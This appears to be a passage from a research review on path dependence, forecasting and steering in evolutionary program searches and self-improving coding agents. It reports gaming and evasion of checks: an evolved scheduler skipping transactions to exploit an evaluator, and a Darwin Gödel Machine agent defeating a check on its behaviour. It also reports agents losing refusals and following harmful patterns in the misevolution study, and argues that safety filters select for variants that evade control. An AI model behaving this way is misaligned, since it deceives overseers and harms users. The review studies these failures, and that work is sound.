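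A common compromise is to abandon runs that stop improving, but a rule that dropped a run after ten generations without improvement would have ended Population A at generation 38, just before its potentiation jumped.

Run length also matters. The table shows how many generations of computation each success would have required if the researchers had stopped all 1,000 runs earlier.

| Runs stopped at generation | Successes | Generations per success |
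|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 75,000 |
| 120 | 2 | 60,000 |
| 172 | 3 | about 57,300 |
| 200 | 3 | about 66,700 |

The differences are small, and one more success at any point would change them, so these runs don't show whether many short runs or fewer long ones would have been better.

### Forty runs of three strategies

In the IBM Research study *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues measured this trade-off for searches that use a language model. They ran three strategies 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. OpenEvolve uses islands and an archive, EvoX changes its own selection rule during the run, and AdaEvolve adjusts its islands and prompts when progress slows. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the programs.

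The researchers didn't need new runs to study smaller budgets. They cut the recorded runs off at iteration t and calculated the expected best score from k of the 40. If the 40 scores are M₁ to M₄₀ in ascending order, it is

E(k) = Σⱼ Mⱼ × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the probability that run j is the best of k randomly chosen runs. The formula gives the average result when k = 1 and the best result when k = 40.

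The best way to divide a budget of iterations among runs depended on the strategy, the task and the size of the budget. With 800 iterations on PRISM, a task about serving language models efficiently, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve gained nothing after iteration 40. Oved and colleagues could identify the best split only after running the whole grid, and they leave open how to predict it beforehand.

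The table gives the average score of one run, followed by the best of 40. Higher is better throughout.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers, × 10⁻³) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Heilbronn triangles (× 10⁻²) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |
| PRISM | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |

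On Cloudcast, EvoX is the worst choice with one run and the best with 40. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve leads with one run and EvoX with 40. On the fifth task, circle packing, the two are practically tied at both budgets. Restarts favor strategies whose results vary widely, because only the best run counts. But the best run may be a fluke, and 40 new runs of each strategy might produce a different ranking. Oved and colleagues treat the ranking at the full budget as correct, so their estimates of how often smaller budgets mislead don't account for this uncertainty.

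PRISM shows a limit of restarting. EvoX's best of 40 runs was only 0.002 above its average run, and it reached that score with 32 runs of 60 iterations, less than a quarter of the budget. AdaEvolve found a better program, which scored 26.788. If nearly every run stops at about the same score whatever its history, the obstacle is something the runs share, such as the strategy or the model, and restarting with the same setup won't remove it.

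Another explanation for the transaction scores is that the evaluator rewarded programs for finishing a workload quickly and checked their schedules for duplicates but not for missing transactions. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction in each of three workloads and skipped the other 297. This exploit appeared in two of its 40 runs. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions, and only EvoX's scheduled them all.

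If both AdaEvolve runs with the exploit scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, below the average of either rival. The exploit would then account for AdaEvolve's lead even in the single-run column. A researcher who made three AdaEvolve runs would have had about a 15% chance of hitting the exploit, and one who made all 40 would have kept it as the winner. More restarts increase the chance of finding flaws in the evaluator as well as good programs.

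### Testing one remedy at a time

In *AdaEvolve*, Cemri and colleagues (2026) removed the system's components one by one to see which ones helped, because comparing whole systems can't show this. AdaEvolve starts with the same program on a few islands. It gives more iterations to islands that have recently made progress, passes the best programs to the next island in a ring, and creates a new island when all the existing ones stall. If progress still doesn't resume, a separate language model studies the failed attempts and suggests a different approach, such as replacing a greedy method with dynamic programming. The table shows the average score of three runs for each version; higher is better.

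| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Iterations shared equally among islands | 2.618 | 0.619 |
| Always two islands | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Always five islands | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| Fixed rate of exploration | 2.591 | 0.681 |
| No suggested approaches | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Starting with more islands didn't reliably help. Five islands did worse than two on circle packing and better on signal processing, where the five-island runs also varied most. Removing the suggestions, which change what the language model writes without changing the population, caused the largest loss on both tasks. In one circle-packing run, the score stalled at 2.541 from iteration 7 to iteration 15, then reached 2.610 in the next iteration, after the system suggested a standard method for optimizing positions. Runs without suggestions stayed near the earlier score,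 so at least on this task, the search lacked an idea that a single prompt could supply.

The evidence for AdaEvolve's way of creating islands is weaker. The full system's 0.718 on signal processing equals its best run in the paper's main comparison, where three runs averaged 0.698, so the table may exaggerate the losses. The published rule also seems inconsistent with the system's behavior. An island counts as stalled when a running average of its squared relative improvements is 0.02 or less, so one that improved by 10% at every iteration would average only 0.01 and count as stalled. Yet in the signal-processing run that Cemri and colleagues describe in detail, no single reported gain exceeded 14.6%, and the system never created an island. The software presumably applies conditions that the formula leaves out.

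New islands in AdaEvolve don't bring new ancestors, since each begins with a random program from the archive. Exchanging programs between islands also gradually removes their separation. If exchanges happen every 15 iterations, as the timing in one run suggests, a program that keeps winning reaches all five islands after four exchanges, at iteration 60 of 100.

Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters how TurboEvolve distributes a pool of starting programs among its islands. They collected the pool from earlier runs and compared three ways of dividing it on one mathematical task:

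- Random division ignored how similar the programs were.
- Clustering put programs with similar code on the same island.
- Clustering with exchange also replaced some weak programs on each island with strong ones from other clusters, while protecting the island's own best.

With the full pool, the three methods differed only slightly because all of them mainly refined programs that were already strong. When the researchers removed the best 20% of the pool, clustering with exchange improved for longer and finished ahead of random division. So separate starting points mattered most when there was no strong early leader. This result fits the earlier account of takeover, but it comes from a single task.

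### Moving discoveries between lineages

All these methods try to keep promising lines alive. Another approach is to let most lines end but try to pass on what they learned. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) does this with coding agents that rewrite themselves. It builds on the Huxley–Gödel Machine, in which an agent revises itself after studying one of its own failures. In the newer system, an agent can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its failed attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. It works out what the other agent did differently and writes its own version instead of copying the code.

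Comparing agents helps narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose any of ten parts of an agent could explain why it failed a task. If another agent shares six of those parts and solved the task, the fault probably lies in the remaining four, and a random guess is right one time in four instead of one in ten. Liu and colleagues show in a simple mathematical model that this speeds up improvement. In the model, an agent solves a task only if all the parts the task needs are correct. But each part has one correct version regardless of the others, so the model leaves out sign epistasis.

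On 60 Polyglot tasks, Liu and colleagues' starting agent solved 50.8%. After 200 task evaluations, their best agent solved 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley–Gödel Machine with the same budget. Without comparisons between lineages, their method scored 74.6%. This version still compared an agent's own attempts, yet it scored 3.3 points below the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. That gap probably reflects differences between runs, and Liu and colleagues say they could do only a few independent runs. They also call the method history-dependent. Early in a run, few agents have attempted the same tasks, so there is little to compare.

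*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a population can solve that its best agent can't. It subtracts the best agent's score from the population's coverage, which is the share of tasks that at least one evolved agent solves. The paper's own method, population-centred evolution, draws on every agent that has attempted the task, while the comparison method, Group-Evolving Agents, shares experience only among the agents chosen as parents.

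| Benchmark | Method | Coverage | Best agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Shared among parents | 84.2% | 70.0% | 14.2 |
| SWE-bench | Whole population | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | Shared among parents | 100% | 85.6% | 14.4 |
| Polyglot | Whole population | 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

In one case, 17 agents had attempted the same problem from the Django software project. Six had solved it and ten had submitted nothing. A language model compared their logs and pointed out that allowing more retries hadn't prevented empty submissions. The parent agent could finish without checking whether it had produced a solution, so the child received that check and a limited number of repair attempts.

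Some of the gap comes from luck rather than from knowledge that the best agent lacks. Yan and colleagues tested one selected Polyglot agent from the comparison method five times. It averaged 92%, but its five attempts together solved all 60 tasks, so twenty copies of a single agent would also show a gap. Population-centred evolution still did better when the researchers retested the selected agents, scoring 96.0% against 92.0% on Polyglot and 70.3% against 66.3% on SWE-bench. It also scored higher on tasks held back from the search. The retests and held-back tests used only the best agent from one run of each method, whereas the table averages two runs on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot.

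Sharing information between agents did not make their ancestry more diverse. The archive never deleted an agent, yet in every Polyglot run of population-centred evolution, the lineage of the best agents was in place by generation 2. In one run, a single generation-1 agent that solved 42 of the 60 tasks was a parent of all 16 later children, and it produced an agent that solved 59. The comparison method also returned repeatedly to one early agent, which solved 50 tasks, but its best child solved only 54. Relying on one early ancestor did little harm when its descendants could use what the rest of the population had learned.

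In population-centred evolution, the largest gains came from parents that scored below the median of their populations. One edit raised their scores by 17 to 19 tasks, compared with 6 to 8 for the largest gains in the other method. On Polyglot, a control version that gave the editor a separate summary of every agent's attempt reached 93.3%, while versions that supplied patterns found across the whole population reached at least 98.3%. Each control ran only once.

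Transfer can pass on only what some agent has already achieved. On SWE-bench, about 15% of the tasks were not solved by any agent under either method, and sharing experience across the whole population raised coverage by less than one percentage point.

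## Can the end of a run be predicted from its beginning?

Archives, islands and restarts all use computation on lineages that may never produce good results. They would waste less if researchers could tell early which runs and candidates were likely to do well. Replays are too slow for this, so a useful forecast has to rely on something quicker to obtain, such as current scores or the shape of the family tree.

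### How much chance leaves open

Even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, because later mutations and choices of parents are partly random. Suppose that replays from a saved state reach some outcome with probability p, and that a forecaster who sees the state gives the outcome a probability of q. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the result, which counts as 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is

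p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the forecast, so no forecast made from that state can have a lower expected score. At p = 0.4 this limit is 0.24, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. At generation 39, when 40% of the replays of Ferguson and Lalejini's Population A succeeded, knowing the exact probability of success would hardly have improved on a 50% forecast. Once practically all replays succeeded, the limit was close to zero.

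A forecast can have a low Brier score without being useful. Forecasting 0.3%, the overall success rate, for each of Ferguson and Lalejini's 1,000 original runs would have scored about 0.003 without helping anyone choose between them. Choosing requires knowing how the probability of success, p, differs from run to run. If p averages m, a forecaster who knows only m has an expected score of m(1 − m). A forecaster who knows each run's p has an expected score that is lower by exactly the variance of p across the runs.

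In the earlier invented example, 45 of the 50 runs with a certain data structure at round ten ended with program A, compared with 5 of the other 50. A forecaster who knows only that half of all runs end with A has an average squared error of 0.25, which falls to 0.09 if the forecaster also knows the data structure. Knowing the state of a run therefore helps a forecaster only to the extent that the run is path-dependent.

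A few replays don't give a good forecast either. If a forecaster uses the share of n replays that succeed as the predicted probability, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n), where p is the true probability of success. At p = 0.4, five replays give 0.288, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The forecaster needs more than 24 replays to do better than that.

### Why the best score is a poor guide

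The best current score takes no extra work to measure, but it can stay the same while the odds change, as it did in Population A. It also describes only one candidate, and Yan and colleagues found that a population can solve tasks its best agent can't. Two runs with equally good best agents can therefore differ in how useful the rest of the population is to later generations. The amount of computation matters too, since it changed the ranking of the strategies that Oved and colleagues compared.

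Early scores can also be systematically too high. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tested many coding agents in parallel and found that easy tasks usually finished first. Many agents succeeded on the first ten tasks to finish, but their success rates fell quickly as results from harder tasks came in. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks. A search that picks parents after ten results would partly favor agents whose harder tasks were still unfinished.

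### Judging agents by their descendants

Wang and colleagues used finished searches to check the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that better coding agents are also better at improving themselves. They calculated how closely each agent's own score tracked the best score among its descendants. They did the same for SICA, an earlier self-improving system that always edits its best agent so far.

| System | Measure of an agent's prospects | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
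|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | Success of its descendants | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for between 8% and 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The way the searches chose parents may have lowered the correlations. Both systems favour high scorers, so low scorers rarely had descendants and mostly dropped out of the comparison, and correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores is narrower.

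The Huxley–Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests the whole clade has passed by the number the clade has taken. Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tests and its descendants 18 of 60, while agent B has passed 8 of 20 and its descendants 39 of 60. A has the better score of its own, 60% against 40%. But B's clade has passed 59% of its tests and A's only 38%, so B is more likely to become the next parent.

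The choice is still partly random. For each agent, the system draws a number from the range of pass rates that would fit its clade's results so far, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its agent is sometimes chosen. The ranges narrow as the budget runs out, and the system increasingly picks the leaders.

An average is an odd measure for a search that needs only one excellent agent. If nine descendants each pass 20% of their tests and one passes 70%, the average is 25% when all ten take the same number of tests. The system compensates by giving more tests to agents that do well. If the best agent took half of all the tests, the clade's overall pass rate would be 45%.

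A new agent has no descendants, so at first its clade's pass rate is just its own. The method can correct a low initial estimate only if the agent gets children despite it. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.78 from the finished tree, comparing each agent's best descendant with its descendants on other branches. They left out the agent itself and the branch that contained the best descendant. The result shows that branches from the same ancestor tend to do similarly well, but not that an estimate made halfway through a run predicts the second half.

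The Huxley–Gödel Machine's advantage also depends on how the correlation is calculated. The table gives more weight to agents whose estimates rest on more tests. When every agent counted equally, the Huxley–Gödel Machine's correlation on SWE-bench was only 0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although its correlation on Polyglot was 0.87.

The three systems then searched with the same models, the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests. The starting agent solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley–Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%. The top two differ by two tasks on SWE-bench and about two on Polyglot, where they scored 30.5% and 27.1%. Luck could easily produce differences that small.

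The Huxley–Gödel Machine also used less computation, 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but much of that reduction probably came from running edits and tests in parallel. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that reached 78.3% on the same 60 tasks. Because that system used a different language model, its score doesn't show which way of choosing parents is better.

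### Forecasting an edit before testing it

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, forecast the effect of a single edit. They extended the hyperagents that Zhang and colleagues introduced, which can rewrite their own improvement procedure, and added a separate forecasting program:

1. The chosen parent drafts a change to its own code.
2. The forecasting program gives a language model the change, the parent's results and records of earlier edits. On coding tasks, the model estimates the probability that the new agent will solve each task, submit a patch that fails, run out of time or steps, or submit nothing.
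3. The program turns these estimates into a predicted score and subtracts its average past error.
4. If the predicted score is lower than the parent's actual score, the parent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once.
5. The system tests the new agent whatever the forecast, and stores the forecast with the results.

Every five generations, an agent also rewrites the forecasting program. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better on the next five edits.

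On Polyglot, Xie and colleagues ran each version five times for 40 generations. For every run, they averaged the success rate of all new agents on ten tasks. The table gives the median run's figure and the average number of tokens per run.

| Version | Average success of new agents | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 17.0% | 49 million |
| Every draft revised, no forecast | 29.25% | 139 million |
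| Drafts revised only after a poor forecast | 29.5% | 170 million |
| Every draft revised, with a forecast | 36.5% | 208 million |

Forecasts with selective revision raised the figure from 17.0% to 29.5%, but asking the agent to reconsider every draft without a forecast did almost as well and used fewer tokens. Comparing the two versions that revised every draft best isolates the effect of the forecast, which added about seven points.

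The forecast did less to improve the best agents. Xie and colleagues tracked the best score found so far and averaged it over each run, which rewards finding good agents early. With equal token budgets, selective revision scored 10.9% higher on this measure than no revision, but only 3.9% higher than revising every draft without a forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the second difference includes zero.

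Some of the gain came from catching broken code. In one case, an edit left instructions outside a string of text, so the program could no longer run. The forecast gave an 88% chance that runs would not finish, and the agent repaired the error, which a syntax check would also have found. The repaired agent then solved 11 tasks.

In runs on paper review and robot rewards, the forecasts were worse when the code change was withheld, so they did contain information about the edits. The rewritten forecasting programs were also more accurate than the versions they replaced in 19 of 28 comparisons on later edits. At least that many wins would happen about 4% of the time if the two were equally good and the comparisons independent. The forecasts were still rough. In one comparison, rewriting lowered the error from 0.617 to 0.595, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 0 and an equal probability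 for all four outcomes scores 0.75. Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

Each forecast covers one edit, so it doesn't predict where a lineage will end up. The revision rule may work against long-term progress, because it prompts a rewrite whenever the next agent looks likely to score below its parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored below their parents. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the forecasts to sequences of edits whose early steps bring little gain, but have not tried it.

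### Do family trees forecast success?

Biologists often measure a population's diversity by how distantly its members are related. Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, tested whether this measure predicts success better than counting different behaviours. They reasoned that distant relatives are probably far apart on the fitness landscape, so if one were lost, it would be hard to evolve again.

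The main measure is the average number of steps through the family tree between pairs of members. Five siblings that all behave differently have five behaviours, but any two of them are only two steps apart, one up to the shared parent and one down. Two programs whose last common ancestor lived three generations ago have at most two behaviours but are six steps apart.

The main test used an artificial problem that rewards exploring many paths at once. Hernandez and colleagues ran populations of 500 for 500,000 generations, with 50 runs for each of five ways of choosing parents. They measured how much a population's past diversity improved predictions of its current fitness, beyond what past fitness alone provided. Diversity of ancestry improved predictions substantially more than diversity of behaviour for the three selection methods designed to maintain diversity, even tens of thousands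 of generations ahead.

The effect was much weaker on four harder problems, which included evolving programs and networks that sort numbers. Where the two measures differed noticeably, ancestry still did better.

Selection methods that kept more distantly related lineages tended to produce higher final fitness on the main problem, except for purely random selection. However, someone deciding which run to continue needs to compare runs of the same method, and among those Hernandez and colleagues found no consistent correlation between ancestral diversity and fitness. With one method the correlation was negative, apparently because populations lost diversity as they approached a good solution. In a pilot, the team had seen a strong positive correlation for lexicase selection, the method in Ferguson and Lalejini's replays, but it disappeared when they repeated the experiment with new random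 seeds.

Past diversity can also improve predictions of fitness within one run without showing which of two runs will do better. Higher diversity may go with higher fitness in one run and lower fitness in another, or diversity may partly indicate how far a run has progressed, because both quantities change over time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that early measurements could one day identify promising runs. So far, they report from informal experience that the first few generations help show whether a selection method's settings are right, which lets a researcher correct poor settings before using the whole budget.

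### Behaviour is easier to predict than code

How predictable a run is also depends on what one wants to predict. Independent runs may end with programs that behave alike but share little code, so the final behaviour could be predictable even when the code is not.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this question with Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. They started 96 runs, each from a different human-written warrior. In each round, a language model mutated candidates until the search found a new warrior that did well against the earlier ones in the same run. The fitness landscape changed from round to round because the opponents changed.

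Kumar and colleagues measured a warrior's behaviour by its results against 317 human-written warriors it had not met during evolution. They represented its code with a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts get similar lists. Over the rounds, warriors from different runs came to behave more alike, but their code remained about as different as before. The warriors also beat or tied with more of the human-written opponents.

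The convergence was weak and didn't appear in every run. Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. According to the curve they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. A forecaster could therefore predict the general direction of a run, but little about the particular warrior it would produce. Some of the similarity may come from the measure, since two warriors that beat almost every opponent must have nearly identical results, however differently they play.

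Code may still converge in other systems. An embedding can miss similarities in structure, and Gurkan and colleagues cite an analysis of LLaMEA in which independent runs tended to produce programs with similar structures. If a language model strongly favors certain kinds of code, the code may be predictable from the model alone.

A warrior's code can also help to predict its behaviour. Kumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula that estimated, from a warrior's embedding, what share of the human-written opponents it would beat or tie with. On warriors it had not been fitted to, the formula accounted for 46% of the variation in that share. This could reduce the number of simulations needed, but it does not predict what a warrior's descendants will become.

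The virus experiment in *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* separates the two kinds of prediction more clearly. The researchers began with 60 lineages of a plant virus that had spent 15 rounds of infection in different host plants. All 60 then spent another 15 rounds in tobacco. The researchers then measured how readily each lineage infected plants of up to four species and how much it harmed them.

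Each lineage's past predicted much of its final genome but was a poor guide to its effect on plants. Of the 94 mutations from the first phase, 68 were still present at the end. Only 10 of the 113 mutations that arose in the second phase occurred in more than one lineage. A lineage's earlier ability to infect didn't predict its later ability in three of the four species, and its earlier harm to plants didn't predict its later harm.

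The experiment may overstate both results. The researchers tested only three plants for each lineage and species at the end of the first phase, so measurement noise could have hidden a moderate link between earlier and later traits. The original virus was also presumably already adapted to tobacco, which may have made it easier for all the lineages to do well there. The old mutations may have persisted because 15 rounds gave selection and chance too little time to remove them. More than half of the new mutations didn't change any protein, and if many of the old ones were similar, selection would have done little to remove them.

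## Can people steer an evolving system after its early choices are made?

A developer who can't forecast a run can still watch it and step in when it goes wrong. They can change the starting program, the evaluator, the model and prompt that produce the mutations, the rule for choosing parents, or the point from which the run continues. Once one lineage has filled the population, only some of these changes still have much effect.

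### What still works late in a run

| What the developer changes | Does it work late in a run? |
|---|---|
| Starting program | Hardly, unless the newcomer gets protection from stronger rivals |
| Evaluator | Yes, but slowly if the surviving programs are alike |
| Mutating model or prompt | Yes, from the next child onwards |
| Choice of parents | Only if the run has kept different lineages |
| Return to an earlier ancestor | Yes, if the run saved it, but all later work is lost |

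The starting program strongly influences how a system evolves, but developers have only a short time to make effective changes to it. In the search that shortened prompts by deleting tokens, even small differences between starting templates affected the final accuracy. A developer can insert a new program later, but it will probably lose to programs that have already been improved many times, as the agents that started from scratch did in AgentGA's last rounds.

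A new prompt or a better model affects the next child regardless of its ancestry. In AdaEvolve's circle-packing run, a suggested method was enough to end a stall. A model can also rewrite an entrenched feature together with the code that depends on it. Agents that rewrite themselves take some of this control from their developers, because they can ignore or postpone changes the developers would have wanted.

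Changing how a run chooses parents helps only if its stored programs differ from one another. If they all descend from the same recent ancestor, a new selection rule can only choose among near-copies. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, by contrast, kept the two weak agents that led to its best one.

Returning to an ancestor from before an unwanted trait appeared is the surest way to remove it. If the trait appeared once and then stayed, the halving method from replay experiments can find its origin in a lineage of 1,000 programs with about ten tests. But the trait may evolve again. If 60% of replays from the chosen ancestor acquire it, a single return has a 40% chance of avoiding it, and the chance that at least one of three returns avoids it is 78%. Penalizing the trait in the evaluator as well should improve those odds.

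### The breeder's equation

A new evaluator can only choose among the programs that exist. Animal and plant breeders have a formula for how quickly such a choice changes a population:

R = h²S

S, the strength of selection, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and R, the response, is how far the next generation's average moves. In species that reproduce sexually, h² counts only the gene effects that add up, because sex breaks up combinations of genes, while a program copied whole passes on its combinations too.

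A developer might decide halfway through a run that programs should also be fast. Running times vary because of both differences in code, which children inherit, and measurement noise, which they don't. The fastest fifth of programs become parents. The table compares a varied population with one in which a takeover has left only small inherited differences, assuming normally distributed running times.

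| | Before a takeover | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of inherited differences | 20 ms | 2 ms |
| Standard deviation of noise | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Heritability, h² | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Apparent advantage of the parents, S | 31 ms | 14 ms |
| Gain in the next generation, R | 25 ms | 0.5 ms |

After the takeover, the chosen parents still measure 14 ms faster than average, but most of that difference is luck, and their children gain almost nothing. Better measurement helps only a little because there is so little inherited variation to select. Even with no noise, the gain would be 2.8 ms.

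Mutation has to rebuild that variation. If it adds a variance of 4 ms² per generation, returning to a standard deviation of 20 ms takes about 100 generations, even if selection and drift remove none of it in the meantime. The searches in EvoTrace lasted only 100 iterations. The bacteria that Travisano and colleagues moved to maltose adapted despite starting from single clones, but each population contained many millions of cells in which mutations could occur. Adaptation is also faster when the old score ignored some differences between programs, because the population may still contain fast and slow programs with equal scores. Selection under a new objective can act on those differences immediately.

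The breeder's equation leaves out the average difference between parents and their own children, which matters when a language model writes the mutations. The geneticist George Price split the change in a population's average into this difference and the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which is the effect of selection. *From episodes to populations* points out that the covariance has to be recalculated every generation, so a measurement made early in a run is of little use for a much later generation. With random mutation, the average difference between parents and children is often small or harmful, but a prompt can make it large. If the developer asks for faster code and children turn out 5 ms faster than their parents on average, the population gains 5 ms per generation without needing any variation to select from. That is ten times the gain from selection after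 the takeover, which explains why a new prompt can still work when a new evaluator has little effect.

### Traits that nobody asked for

Steering through the evaluator also works only if the score measures what the developer wants. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this by rescoring 30 combinations of run and problem from the programming contests in EvoTrace, where a public score guided the search and the contest site judged final entries on private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that a better public score came with a worse private one. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its private rating by 1,610 even though its public score rose. Each system had only seven or eight combinations on average, so the 30% may reflect only two or three problems per system.

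Selection can also reward a program for avoiding the task, as when AdaEvolve's best schedulers skipped most of their transactions. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent scored well by defeating a check on its behaviour instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

Once such a trait has spread, selection favours descendants that keep it, and later changes may come to depend on it. Private tests that the search never sees can help a developer notice the trait. If the developer keeps using those tests to decide which runs continue, the private score becomes another target of selection and the tests lose their value. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, lists feedback quality and independent validation among the main constraints on the field.

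### Misevolution in self-changing agents

A trait can also disappear because no score measures it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to undesirable or harmful results. They tested changes to an agent's language model, memory and tools, and to the workflow that coordinates several agents.

Researchers compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. Scores on standard safety tests fell in every model trained this way. In a separate run of 200 training steps, the researchers tested safety every ten steps and found a gradual decline. A computer-using agent trained on tasks that targeted its recent failures also stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites.

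The memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and summarized strategies from its attempts. The researchers then measured how it responded to requests for harmful code, with and without those summaries in its prompt.

| | Without notes | With notes from three rounds |
|---|---|---|
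| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the request successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The model itself did not change, so the notes must have caused the difference. A prompt full of advice on software problems may lead a model to treat the next request as another software problem, even if the agent has not learned to value harmful code. Adding ordinary coding advice that the agent had not written to the prompt would test this. If refusals fell just as far, the agent's history would matter less than the kind of text in its prompt.

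In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote records of past customer and patient interactions and gave them to seven leading models, in 40 cases covering sales, service, medicine and finance. The records made some actions look successful even though they served people badly. Models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern in more than 60% of the cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The test shows that models will follow a misleading history, but because the researchers wrote the records, it doesn't show how often agents build up such a history on their own. They report similar results from simulations of whole conversations.

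Tools added a third kind of risk. Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and they failed to recognize and reject malicious external tools in nearly 93%.

Most of these systems have no population of competing agents, so the results are better evidence about inheritance than about selection. A self-changing agent passes on whatever its update procedure keeps, and the procedures here aimed at better task performance. Because safety declined gradually, developers who save every version and test safety as often as Shao and colleagues did could return to an earlier version before it falls far, although they would also lose the skills gained since.

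### When early choices are worth keeping

Path dependence can preserve good early traits as well as bad ones. Whether or not people like a feature, it persists when later code depends on it or when mutation can't reach it.

In Rong He's experiments with written instructions, a planted error about how to write counts survived every revision. Scores held up far better in the second study, where the editor couldn't change a useful line about answer format. This is evidence that locking a good early choice works, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

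Without such a lock, a good trait depends on continued selection. Avida populations soon lost computations that stopped earning rewards. SE-Agent's coding score did not reward refusals, and its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points in three rounds.

A developer therefore has two ways to keep a desirable trait. One is to test for it in every generation and discard candidates that lack it, which works only as well as the test. The other is to put it in code that the search can't edit, like the fixed program that checked every proof in Li and colleagues' experiment. Uneditable code also preserves any mistakes in it, as the fixed skeleton in AlphaEvolve does, so the developer has to know early on which choices to protect from editing.

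### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these cases people still decide what gets copied. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels ask what happens if people stop deciding. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

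The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and whatever copies itself best becomes common. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes one of the paper's examples, Tierra, a system from about 1990 in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Although nobody wrote a fitness score, parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code, then hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared.

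Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less dangerous but not safe. Farmers breed animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help the animals escape. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues describe as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

They also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a safety filter stops 99% of ordinary agents but only 90% of a rare variant, and the survivors multiply back to the original population size, the ratio of variants to ordinary agents grows tenfold each round. A variant that starts as one agent in a thousand would then make up half the population after three rounds. A developer who discards every agent that fails a safety check and breeds from the rest applies the same kind of selection. According to the HUN-REN Centre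 for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues' first remedy is complete, central human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

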